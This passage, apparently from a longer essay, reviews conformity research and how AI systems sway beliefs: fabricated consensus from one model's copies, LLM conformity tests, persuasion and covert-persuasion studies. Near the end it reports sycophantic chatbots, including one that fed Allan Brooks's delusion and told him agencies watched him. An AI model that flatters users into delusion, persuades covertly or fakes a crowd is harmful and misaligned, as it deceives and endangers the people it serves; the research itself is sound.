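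The most useful recent replication is Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023), conducted at the University of Bern. They recruited 210 people on campus and analysed the answers of 202, excluding those who saw through the experiment or failed an attention check. Each participant sat fifth in a row of six, with five accomplices, and judged ten sets of lines. The accomplices gave wrong answers on six sets. On those six, participants followed them 33 percent of the time, ranging from 10 percent on one set to 47 percent on another. Nobody judged the lines alone, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes on the harder sets were ordinary misjudgments.

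Asch's students had nothing to lose by answering wrongly, and critics could reasonably wonder whether people would conform as much if they did. Franzen and Mader therefore paid about half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct line judgment. Errors fell to 25 percent among those paid. A franc is a small sum, and a larger one might have reduced conformity further.

Money can also increase conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman in which 90 people identified figures after hearing two accomplices agree on a wrong answer. The chance of a $20 reward cut conformity by about half when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. People who badly want to be right but can't see the answer for themselves have good reason to rely on others. This suggests that a group could have more influence on important questions than on trivial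 ones when the answers are hard to work out.

### From lines to political opinions

After judging the lines, Franzen and Mader's participants answered five political questions aloud, such as whether trade unions should have more power in Switzerland. The accomplices all answered yes in some groups and all answered no in others. On trade unions, 72 percent of participants said yes when the accomplices said yes, and 29 percent said yes when the accomplices said no. On whether citizens should have more liberties, the figures were 81 and 33 percent. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

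Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 percent and note that it is close to the 33 percent for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The line figure shows how far a group moved people from a correct answer. The political figure is the difference between people whom one group pushed towards yes and people whom another group pushed towards no. Nobody answered the political questions alone for comparison. If the two groups had equal influence, each moved opinion by about 19 points, which is still a large effect for a few strangers who gave no reasons.

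An older experiment did include people who answered alone. Richard Crutchfield, whose 1955 work Franzen and Mader summarise, asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of those who answered alone, 19 percent agreed, compared with 58 percent of those who believed that everyone else had agreed. Participants answered anonymously, so they had less reason to pretend to agree, but only 50 faced group pressure and 40 were in the comparison group.

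Neither experiment involved discussion, but one by Mallinson and Hatemi, which Franzen and Mader also describe, did. Participants gave their opinion on a local political issue and then talked face to face with others for 30 to 45 minutes. Thirty-eight percent changed their minds, compared with 8 percent of those who only read information that contradicted their view. Some of that difference may come from new arguments raised in the discussion, and the study had only 58 participants.

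### Were the students mostly independent?

Volunteers who faced a unanimous group in Asch's main experiment gave the right answer 63 percent of the time. Asch wrote that the lines they were judging had been a stronger force than the majority. In *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, Hodges (2014) argues that psychologists have since turned a story about dissent into one about conformity. The typical student dissented nine times and agreed three times, a pattern that simple fear of standing out doesn't explain well. Hodges interprets the occasional agreement as tact, a way for the student to show the others that he took them seriously while his answers as a whole made clear what he saw.

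In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) doesn't dispute Asch's data but also objects to the habit of teaching only half of it, and blames the incentives of publishers, teachers and journalists. In three widely used introductory textbooks, Lönnqvist found roughly four times as many pages on topics such as conformity, prejudice and aggression as on helping and cooperation.

The count is right, but tact is a less convincing explanation of the errors. Students who had given in often concealed it or played it down, and some spoke of shame or a fear of seeming defective, which is not how people normally describe being polite. Tact also shouldn't depend on whether a line is three inches long or eight, yet errors were more common with the longer lines, where students were probably less sure of themselves.

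The group in these experiments was also plainly wrong, which made it much harder for it to sway anyone. Even so, some students went along when Asch made the difference between the lines as large as seven inches. Students resisted the group on most trials, but its influence was not weak, since it produced hundreds of errors that almost nobody makes alone. Still, Asch's results do not support the expectation that a unanimous crowd, human or artificial, will override most people's judgment on a clear matter of fact.

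### How quickly the influence fades

Near the end of the interview, after explaining the trick, Asch showed some of the lines again to the students who had given in most often. All of them answered correctly, fifteen or twenty minutes after giving wrong answers. Some were astonished to learn what their earlier answers had been.

By then they knew that the group had been lying, so they had good reason to drop its answers. People who never discover a deception may hold on to the group's opinion for longer. Huang, Kendrick and Yu tested how long in a 2014 experiment, *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days*. Participants rated the attractiveness of faces and, after each rating, learned how a group of their peers had supposedly rated the same face. They rated the faces again one day, three days, seven days or three months later. The group's influence was still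 detectable after one and three days, but had gone by the seventh day.

An opinion that lasts three days is more than polite agreement, and Huang, Kendrick and Yu concluded that participants' private views had changed for a short time. But participants saw each group rating once, with no later reminder, whereas residents of a communal house hear the group's view every morning. If the influence of a single exposure fades within a week, a group has to repeat its view to maintain that influence, and living together allows it to do so.

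### Deep values

People usually have less at stake in judging the length of a line or a stranger's face than in their convictions. Capuano and Chekroun list an experiment by Aramovich and colleagues in which 170 students gave opinions about torture in an online chat. The majority swayed them, more in public than in private, and some of its influence persisted in a later questionnaire. But students with strong moral convictions about torture resisted better, both publicly and privately. In another study on their list, by Lisciandra and colleagues, people conformed less on moral norms than on social norms and matters of decency.

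Even people with firm convictions don't always speak up. Bolderdijk and Cornelissen asked 93 vegetarians and vegans to sign a petition for vegan food. When the majority around them refused, they tended not to sign either. They are unlikely to have stopped caring about the subject in those few minutes. A group can stop people from expressing a value long before it changes that value, and an observer who sees only the unsigned petition can't tell which has happened.

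Most of these groups were also strangers to the person they influenced. Franzen and Mader don't know whether friends would have put more pressure on their participants or made it easier to disagree. At one of Asch's three colleges, students often knew the accomplices and would meet them again. They seemed the most upset by the disagreement but gave in no more often than the others, with error rates of 33 percent compared with 43 and 39 percent at the other two. But the colleges differed in other ways, and this one taught its students to value independence. In a more recent replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

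The line task may also understate how much groups can influence people, because the students could see the lines for themselves. Asch pointed out that in social and political life people often rely on others for the facts, and he expected a majority to have more influence when the evidence was harder to see. A recruit who is told that the messiah has come, for example, cannot check the claim by looking, as the students could.

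A recruit has had a lifetime to form her values, and Asch thought it unreasonable to expect one brief episode to change anyone permanently. His volunteers knew that they were in an experiment and would soon be back among people who saw lines the way they did. No researcher could ethically keep someone among unanimous accomplices for months to see whether her religion changed, so evidence about such changes has to come from groups that people joined on their own.

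## Whether one repeated voice counts as many: theory and tests

A visitor could hear Miss Lee's doctrine from a dozen sincere members, but what they knew about the Lord of the Second Advent came from her. Software can multiply a single source much further, because an operator can run one model through as many agents or accounts as they like. We can calculate how much such agreement should influence a listener, but only experiments can show how much it does, and the two often differ.

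### What agreement is worth

Suppose a person gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true. Someone then endorses it who judges such claims correctly 70 percent of the time, whether they are true or false. This speaker is 7/3 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by that ratio. The person starts with odds of 3 to 7, so after n independent voices:

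odds = (3/7) × (7/3)^n

One voice brings the odds to 1, a 50 percent chance. Three independent voices bring the chance to about 84 percent, and five to about 97 percent. But if four of the five only repeat the first, the five voices reflect only one judgment, and the chance stays at 50 percent.

In practice, copying is seldom so complete. In *Majority rules*, a review of experiments on how people use the opinions of a majority, Mercier and Morin (2019) describe two friends, Lana and Patricia, who both call an acquaintance rude. If Patricia thinks so only because Lana told her, her opinion adds little, but it still adds something because she may have her own reasons for trusting Lana's judgment of people. In the example above, suppose that the second speaker is as likely to echo the first as to judge the claim for herself. Her agreement then raises the chance that the claim is true from 50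 to about 57 percent, while a fully independent second voice would raise it to 70.

Listeners usually don't know whether the voices are copies, and even a slight suspicion that they are makes a large difference. The table gives the chance that the claim is true after a number of voices have all endorsed it, for listeners with different initial levels of suspicion.

| Unanimous voices | Certainly independent | 10% suspicion that all are copies | 50% suspicion that all are copies | Certainly copies |
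|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 58% | 51% | 50% |

To a listener who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the voices are copies, ten voices in agreement are weaker evidence than three. If ten people judge separately and each is right 70 percent of the time, they will all endorse a true claim less than 3 percent of the time, so unanimity is a sign of copying. (It isn't suspicious on an easy question, which nearly everyone gets right.) Adding a few dissenters would make a fabricated crowd more believable to a careful listener, but in Asch's experiments a single dissenter removed most of the majority's influence.

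Some questions call for a number, such as how many people attended a rally, and listeners can then average the estimates they hear. Suppose n people give equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two have the same correlation ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If each estimate has a variance of σ², the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent estimates would give σ²/n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent estimates that the correlated ones are worth:

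effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five voices with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are equivalent to about 1.2. Adding more voices can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit at 0.8 is 1.25. The formula applies to averaged estimates, so 2.8 is not a valid count of endorsements for the earlier example.

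### Experiments in which people discount copies

In 1977 the psychologist David Wilder had participants hear from four people who agreed, and varied only how he described them. Mercier and Morin report that the four persuaded least when Wilder presented them as one group, more as two groups of two, and most as four separate individuals. Ten years later, Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty gave students arguments about how to organise an examination. The arguments came either from three students who had thought about the matter separately or from a committee of three. The committee persuaded participants less than the separate students did, and no more than a single student.

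An enclosed group may exert less consensus pressure than its size suggests. Thirty members of one church who share a house look much more like a single group than like thirty separate individuals, so an alert recruit might count them as one voice. If such recruits still adopt the group's beliefs, it is probably more because of affection and belonging than because thirty people agree.

People also consider why others agree. Conway and Schaller asked participants to play an executive with the final say on a large purchase. All the executive's colleagues favoured the same option, but in one condition their boss had ordered them to. Participants went against the majority more often when they knew about the order. Mercier and Morin's review also describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which four informants had each seen the evidence. In a rival group of six, only one person had seen it,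 and the rest had passed her report along a chain. Adults sided with the four eyewitnesses. Four-year-olds did so when the two groups were equal in size, but not reliably when the chain was longer.

A group can be reliable even when its members aren't independent, because people who discuss a question can catch each other's mistakes. Richardson and Keil, in *Does informational independence always matter?*, found that children considered a small group discussion more accurate than ten times as many independent informants. A panel of AI agents that appears to deliberate might seem more credible for the same reason, whether or not the discussion corrects any mistakes.

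### The same man three times

In these experiments, people could compare separate voices with connected ones. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, studied a simpler case, in which one person makes the same point several times. They told 177 students about a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners that had discussed preserving open land. Some students read one statement in favour, from Jim. Others read three similar statements, either all from Jim or one each from Jim, Mark and John. The students estimated what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The average estimate was 57 percent after one statement, 66 percent after three from Jim, and 72 percent after three from different men.

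Most students remembered how many people they had read, and the result held among them. In a second experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party who wanted a more moderate policy on reproductive rights. Some also saw two exact copies of the message on the same page, as though the software had printed it three times. These students estimated support within the party at 44 percent, compared with 38 percent among students who saw the message once. Even those who knew they had read identical copies from one man gave higher estimates.

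Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity. An opinion people have encountered several times comes to mind easily, and in ordinary life an opinion usually becomes familiar because many people hold it. A reaction-time experiment supported this explanation. Students who had read Jim's opinion three times were quicker to recognise related words such as "tree" and "nature", and the quicker students tended to give higher estimates of support for his opinion.

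According to the paper's summary, one person repeating an opinion was on average 90 percent as influential as three people. That figure needs care because it appears to compare the estimates themselves, and by that measure even a single statement in the New Jersey experiment scores 79 percent. Jim's repetition raised estimates above the single-statement level by about 59 percent as much as three men did. In a smaller experiment about hiring a chief executive for the music company Napster, repetition had roughly the full effect of three speakers, and it made students just as ready to recommend an outside candidate.

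Prior knowledge of a group's views offered some protection against the effect of repetition. When 110 Harvard students read the argument for moderation on abortion, repetition raised their estimates from 43 to 63 percent if the writer belonged to the fictitious Belgian party. If he was a Republican, their estimates stayed at about 40 percent, presumably because they already knew where Republicans stood. A newcomer to a movement, or a person asking a chatbot what physicists think, is more like the students judging the Belgian party.

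All these experiments measured what people thought others believed, not whether their own beliefs changed. Weaver and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which one student gave either one argument or three for compulsory examinations. The three arguments persuaded participants no more than the one did. Those participants probably already knew that their fellow students disliked examinations, so the experiment may not show how repetition affects people without such knowledge.

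Factual claims may be more vulnerable to repetition by a single voice. People believe repeated statements more than new ones, which psychologists call the truth effect. Roggeveen and Johar set out two explanations: the repeated statement feels familiar, or people come to attribute it to several sources. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012) found that repetition made people more likely to accept false information and more confident in eyewitnesses, but the number of sources made no such difference. On this evidence, one assistant that keeps stating a falsehood may be nearly as persuasive as several.

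### Four articles and one expert

A different kind of copying occurs when several people pass on what one person told them. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 Americans invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

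Readers of the four experts were 15 points more confident than those who had read one article on each side, and readers of the single expert were 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference was well within what chance could produce. Careless reading does not explain why it was so small, since most participants could pick out the sources that the articles had cited.

The articles might have added slightly different information, so the next experiment kept the arguments the same. Participants read student essays about a proposed tax in Sweden, and every favourable essay contained the same six facts in a different order and wording. Four essays relying on one source still raised confidence by 11 points over a single essay, almost as much as the 12 points for four essays relying on four sources. These readers had only seen the same reasons repeated, apparently by more people.

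To help people notice the copying, Yousif and colleagues had participants in one experiment identify the sources before giving their rating. A single source still had most of the effect that several sources had. After the researchers removed the most extreme ratings, readers of the single source were somewhat less confident than readers of several, so identifying the sources may have helped a little. A replication gave the same results.

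In another experiment, participants first said whether, in principle, they would find articles more believable if they had separate sources or shared one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16 percent chose a shared source. Those who chose separate sources then showed increases of 20 points for separate sources and 14 points for a shared one. Yousif and colleagues treat this 6-point difference as further evidence of an illusion because it was not statistically significant. But each group in that comparison had only about 40 people, too few to rule out that they gave a shared source slightly less weight.

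The illusion largely disappeared when the claim was about something a person could see. In the last experiment, the articles reported that students had or had not seen a bear on a school campus. Several witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while several articles quoting one witness raised it by only 4. People seem to understand that retelling a sighting adds no evidence, but to have more trouble recognizing this when the repeated claim is about a forecast or policy.

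Treating the two cases differently may make some sense. Mercier and Morin suggest that journalists choose which economist to quote, so four newspapers quoting the same one may be evidence of her quality. The student essays make this explanation less convincing, although readers could have assumed that the students had also picked the most persuasive source.

### Which connections people notice

Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping reports as independent. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested for it by asking people to estimate an unknown number from several computer-generated reports. In one condition the reports shared some of their underlying information, and participants knew enough to correct for the overlap. Many did not, and their estimates moved too far towards the shared information. Others handled the problem well, and prompts that directed attention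 to the overlap helped considerably.

Mercier and Morin find that much of the disagreement between experiments is explained by how participants learn that opinions are connected. People usually respond to concrete information, for example that one informant heard the story from another or that a boss gave an order, but they mostly ignore abstract signs of overlap. In one experiment they cite, telling participants that forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8 made no difference. Mercier and Morin think the reason is evolutionary, since people have always had to ask where a neighbour got a story, while correlation coefficients are recent. That explanation is a hypothesis, but the pattern appears in many kinds of experiment. The articles about Japan's economy don't fit it well, because their shared source was concrete and visible.

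People also tend to give real majorities too little weight. In one study in the review, participants consistently underestimated how likely a majority vote was to pick the better of two options. Most people favour their own opinion over another person's even when they have no reason to think themselves more competent. Readers who show the illusion of consensus, treating one repeated expert like four independent ones, may therefore be giving too much weight to the repetition, too little to the independent experts, or both. Yousif and colleagues' participants' ratings rose only 15 points after they read four separate experts, which does not suggest credulity.

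### Agreement among machines

Agents that run on the same model have learned the same things from the same data. Each answer can be treated as the truth plus two errors, one from the model that recurs in every copy and one that varies from run to run. Asking many copies averages out the second error but not the first. In the formula for the effective number, ρ is the shared error's fraction of the total variance. If four-fifths of the variance is shared, any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1.25 independent answers. Models from different companies should overlap less, but they are unlikely to be independent either, because they learn from much of the same public text.

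Agents that read each other's answers can lose even the independence they started with. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted Asch's method to models that can interpret images, giving them two lines to choose from instead of three. Before a model answered, the prompt listed wrong answers supposedly given by up to ten other participants. Similar tests used colours and numbers of dots. The models did well when they answered alone.

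Most of the models became steadily more likely to give the wrong answer as the list grew, with little sign of the levelling off that Asch found at three opponents. Some came close to agreeing with the list every time. A few large models levelled off at three or four, much as people do. The models also resembled people in conforming less when the list was not unanimous. Conformity fell markedly when 20 percent of the listed answers were correct and nearly vanished when half were.

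The models conformed more when the images were harder to tell apart. They also conformed more when the prompt attributed the wrong answers to scientists, judges or police officers, and less when it attributed them to children or chatbots. Larger models resisted better on simple images but remained easy to sway near the limit of their ability. Bellina and colleagues used open models such as Qwen2.5, which are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to those systems.

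Most of the models conformed more when their answers were public than when they were private. In people this would point to normative influence, but a model has no companions whose approval it could lose. Models may have learned from human writing how people behave in company, though Bellina and colleagues leave the cause open. Whatever the cause, if the second agent in a panel reads the first one's answer before giving its own, and the third reads both, their agreement may reflect little more than the first agent's answer.

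Economists have studied the same process in people as information cascades. In their experiments, each participant privately draws one ball from an urn, hears all the earlier guesses, and then guesses which colour is more common in the urn. In the standard theory, once two people in a row have made the same guess, everyone after them should copy it whatever ball they drew, so later guesses carry no information. Real participants often trust their own ball instead. Mercier and Morin point out that this makes a long run of matching human guesses stronger evidence than the theory implies, because somebody would probably have broken the run if the balls had disagreed with it. An agent that nearly always copies earlier guesses does not provide this safeguard.

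Extra publishers don't always make a model more credulous. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) found that a small model wrongly treated a claim as verified in 75.0 percent of cases with a single publisher and in 78.3 percent when several publishers repeated one source. That difference is too small to count as an effect. The model accepted so many unsupported claims from one publisher that adding others could hardly raise the rate much.

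### What cheap agreement can still do

Agreement among machines is therefore very easy to produce and provides little evidence, but even a listener who knows the evidence is worthless may respond to the agreement as social pressure. Bond describes a proposal by the psychologists Campbell and Fairey about how the number of voices matters to each kind of influence. When people treat others' answers as information, the first voice should have the most effect, because later voices largely repeat it. When people want to avoid standing out, the second and third voices should add more than the first, because disagreeing with one person is common but disagreeing with three begins to feel awkward.

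Asch's results follow the second pattern, while those of an experiment in Latané and Wolf (1981), *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, follow the first. At Ohio State University, 1,008 students signed a questionnaire about local newspapers, putting their names under "Yes" or "No". One of the columns already had up to twelve signatures in it. A single signature swayed about 20 percent of the students who would otherwise have signed on the other side, and each additional one had a smaller effect, roughly as Latané's formula predicts. The earlier signers were strangers who had left, so they couldn't argue or look surprised. Votes and comments from unknown accounts are more like these signatures than like the men in Asch's classroom.

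A common origin should weaken the first kind of influence but leave much of the second intact. A dozen believers who all learned their doctrine from Miss Lee can each still look disappointed when a guest declines to pray. Copies of one model have no disappointment to show. Some people shown a panel of AI agents also dismiss its agreement as one system repeating itself.

Different voices may make one machine seem like several speakers. In *The multiple source effect and synthesized speech*, Lee and Nass had 40 people listen to five favourable reviews of a book, read by either five synthetic voices or one. Those who heard five voices rated the books more highly, expected the public to like them better, and felt more strongly that the speakers were present. The listeners may have taken each voice to represent a different human reviewer rather than a different machine.

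Knowing that several voices come from one source also helps only while a person remembers it. In their last experiment, Weaver and colleagues asked Princeton students how much their fellow students favoured opening professional schools such as a law school, an unpopular idea on campus. One person's repeated arguments did not sway students who answered at once. Others spent about five minutes reading an unrelated science article before answering. In this group, those who had read three statements from one student put support at 4.37 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.55 for those who had read a single statement. The opinion was still familiar to them, but they apparently remembered its source less clearly.

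## What a single AI assistant can do: experiments and case reports

An assistant is only one voice, and in Asch's experiments a lone opponent who gave no reasons changed hardly anyone's answers. Unlike that opponent, an assistant can argue its case, report what most people think, and express approval or disapproval of the user. Users may also trust it as an expert. Its reports of majority opinion and signs of disapproval are closest to what a group provides.

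### Arguing well

In written conversation, AI systems now persuade people more effectively than the best human persuaders researchers have tested them against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

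The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while talking with an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

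Much of the advantage came from speed. The AI systems replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with debaters, who had by then trained against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants felt they had learned less. Persuaders who made more claims generally changed more minds, and false claims seemed to help about as much as true ones.

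The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. After training, the debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12.

A single AI assistant can give as many reasons as several speakers ordinarily would. This makes it hard to compare one assistant with a roomful of believers, because the assistant may well have given more reasons than all of them together.

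Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining 1.9 points probably reflect private acceptance, since nobody was still arguing with these people or waiting for them to agree.

Those participants had signed up to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single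 open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the subject, so it may have had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. An enclosed group has more control over the conversation. Guests at a Moonie workshop sat through lectures on the doctrine whether or not they had asked, and their hosts never left them alone.

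Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, we should see its effects by now, and we don't. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of mass persuasion, but a weaker one to predictions of covert campaigns, which succeed by going unnoticed.

Neither experiment measured group pressure, because a single voice gave reasons and nobody else was present to agree with it or look surprised when the participant didn't. We also can't infer the cause of an effect from its size. In Franzen and Mader's experiment in Bern, accomplices who gave no reasons moved political answers by roughly 19 points in each direction, close to the 21 points that one open conversation with a chatbot produced.

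### Being trusted as an expert

People also follow advice without hearing any argument for it if they think the adviser knows better. *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022), an early comparison of human and artificial advisers, found that which adviser people followed more depended on the task. In one task, 156 people, nearly all Italian, saw eight pictures of between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds each, too briefly to count them. They estimated the number of dots, then saw the pictures again with two estimates, one labelled as a human's and the other as an AI's. One estimate was always 15 percent too high and the other 15 percent too low.

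The participants' new estimates were closer to the AI's than to the human's, differing on average by 26 percent from the AI's and 31 percent from the human's. When asked which source was more accurate, 121 people chose the AI and 21 chose the human, although the two had been equally wrong.

Some of the influence remained after the advice stopped. In a final round without advice, people who had seen the AI guess high gave estimates 35 dots above their original ones. Those who had seen it guess low also went up, but only by 16 dots. That looks like private acceptance, though the final round took place in the same session.

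The second experiment used pictures that had no correct interpretation. Another 102 people looked at dreamlike illustrations from the card game Dixit, each with two descriptions, such as "serenity" and "freedom". One description supposedly came from a human and the other from an AI. Participants marked which fitted better on an 11-point scale with one description at each end. This time they leaned towards the human's description, but only by about a quarter of a point from the midpoint.

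Both effects were small, and Riva and colleagues designed the experiments to study only informational influence. The two sources always disagreed, so participants never faced a consensus. Still, the pattern matches an earlier experiment by Hertz and Wiese, described by Riva and colleagues, in which people followed humans and machines equally on analytical tasks but preferred humans on social ones. Religious and political groups deal mostly with questions of meaning, where people in these studies trusted machines less.

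That preference may not have lasted, at least on policy questions. Riva and colleagues ran their experiments before most people had talked with a capable chatbot, and they warned that their results might not hold later. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy labeled as the work of an AI or a human expert. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and the labels made no difference to that effect, even though most readers believed the labels.

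People respond to information about an assistant's motives. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that, before a conversation began, told people the chatbot intended to persuade them and showed them the chatbot's exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 British policy issues, while a simpler label had only a small effect. Newcomers at a workshop usually know that their hosts want to convert them, but a user who asks a chatbot for neutral advice has no similar warning if its operator has given it a view to promote.

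### Reporting what most people think

An assistant can cite a majority without having to produce one, by telling a user that most economists, most parents or most people in the user's town hold a certain view. This could sway the user, since students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment were swayed by panel lights that indicated other people's answers, even though they never saw anyone answer.

But those students believed that the lights represented people in the same session. A majority that an assistant describes is usually somewhere else and will never learn what the user thinks, so it should work mainly as evidence. Riva and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Coppolino Perfumi and colleagues that fits this. In an online version of Asch's line task, normative influence was weak, but on ambiguous questions about language, participants still treated strangers as a useful source of information.

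A 2019 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, which Riva and colleagues also describe, tested informational and normative influence with an artificial agent. Participants ranked ten artworks by importance, discussed their ranking briefly with the agent, and could then change it. The agent affected the rankings when it used informational tactics, but not when it used normative ones. The result may be out of date because current chatbots converse far better than that agent did, but it supports the assumption that people respond more readily to a machine's evidence than to its social appeals.

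A reported majority also depends entirely on the user's trust in the assistant. If an assistant says that a dozen experts share a belief and the user catches it inventing one of them, the user has reason to doubt the rest, whereas finding out that one of a dozen housemates is a liar would still leave eleven who share the belief.

An assistant may exert some of the same influence without explicitly claiming that a majority holds a view. In experiments by Weaver and colleagues, an opinion seemed more popular when one person repeated it. An assistant that keeps repeating a view could have a similar effect on someone who doesn't know what other people think. A good test would give all participants the same arguments from one assistant, add a sentence about majority opinion for half of them, and ask everyone to estimate how many people hold the view.

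### Approval and rejection

A group can make disagreement unpleasant, and a machine might be able to do the same. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tested whether exclusion by a computer hurts. They used Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Some participants thought they were playing with other people, and some knew they were playing with a computer. Both groups reported lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence, to about the same degree.

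In a second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that the other players, whether human or computer, were following a script. These participants had no reason to take the exclusion personally, but it felt similarly bad. Zadro and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a primitive, automatic sensitivity to the slightest hint of exclusion.

These results are the best reason to think that rejection by an assistant could matter. But they show that exclusion by a computer can hurt people, not that it changes their answers. Participants had not expressed an opinion they could be excluded for, and nothing they said could have brought the ball back. Excluded people sometimes try harder to please those who excluded them, but sometimes they become hostile.

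There is also evidence that people feel less obligation towards machines. In 2022, Mahmoodi and colleagues studied reciprocal conformity, the practice of giving more weight to the opinions of people who have given weight to one's own. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that in a brain region that tracks the weight of others' opinions, advice from humans and AI registered similarly as information, but AI had no weight in matters of reciprocity. In *Neurobiology*, a summary published by LMU, the university of one of the researchers, the neuroscientist Bahrami concludes that people felt a need to be polite only when they thought they were dealing with another person.

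Together, the two studies suggest that a machine can make people feel left out without making them feel they owe it agreement. That sense of obligation made Deutsch and Gerard's theatre-ticket groups so effective. However, Mahmoodi's participants dealt with a supposed AI adviser in a laboratory. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year may care much more about its approval.

Disapproval also has more effect when approval is hard to get, as it was at Daytop Village. A commercial assistant is typically friendly from the start and stays that way. If it did become disapproving, the user could start a new conversation or switch to a competitor in a few seconds, whereas a Daytop resident would have had to move out.

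### Agreement with the user

Assistants more often err in the other direction, toward sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the facts don't warrant it. A sycophantic assistant may strengthen a belief considerably, but the belief is the user's own. A workshop guest who announced his own theory of the messiah would have met with puzzled looks and patient correction, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would have told him that he was on to something. A group makes its converts more alike, while an assistant that agrees with everyone can leave its users with many different convictions.

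Brief agreement from an AI may do little to strengthen a person's views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated political views over several exchanges. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, while conversations meant to strengthen it had no detectable effect. People who have already settled on an opinion about housing or immigration may not become much more confident when one more voice agrees with them.

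The worst reported cases involved much longer conversations and new beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses conversations from people who were harmed by chatbots. One of these people died by suicide, and others spent weeks in a delusion that damaged their relationships and careers. Typical features included chatbots encouraging users' grandiosity, affectionate and intimate language, and mistaken ideas about whether the AI was sentient. Conversations with such relational themes tended to become extremely long.

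Workshop hosts also flattered their guests, but to win them over to an existing doctrine. In the chatbot cases, the doctrine often developed out of the conversation.

### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had no history of mental illness. In 2025, his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about memorising 300 digits of pi. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, Brooks then asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. The conversation moved on to his own theories, and the chatbot, which went by Lawrence, encouraged them.

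Toronto Life reports that Brooks was obsessed within 48 hours. Lawrence guided him through running code he didn't understand, and predicted that his theory might explain consciousness, the nature of the universe and time travel. Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the technology the world depends on was in imminent danger. Fortune (2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours over about three weeks.

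Brooks was still in contact with other people. He texted friends about his discoveries, and they shared his excitement but lacked the expertise to check his claims. He also wrote to security professionals and government agencies. When they didn't reply, Lawrence told him it was because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. The soldier in Oklahoma had explained away his mother's letter in much the same way.

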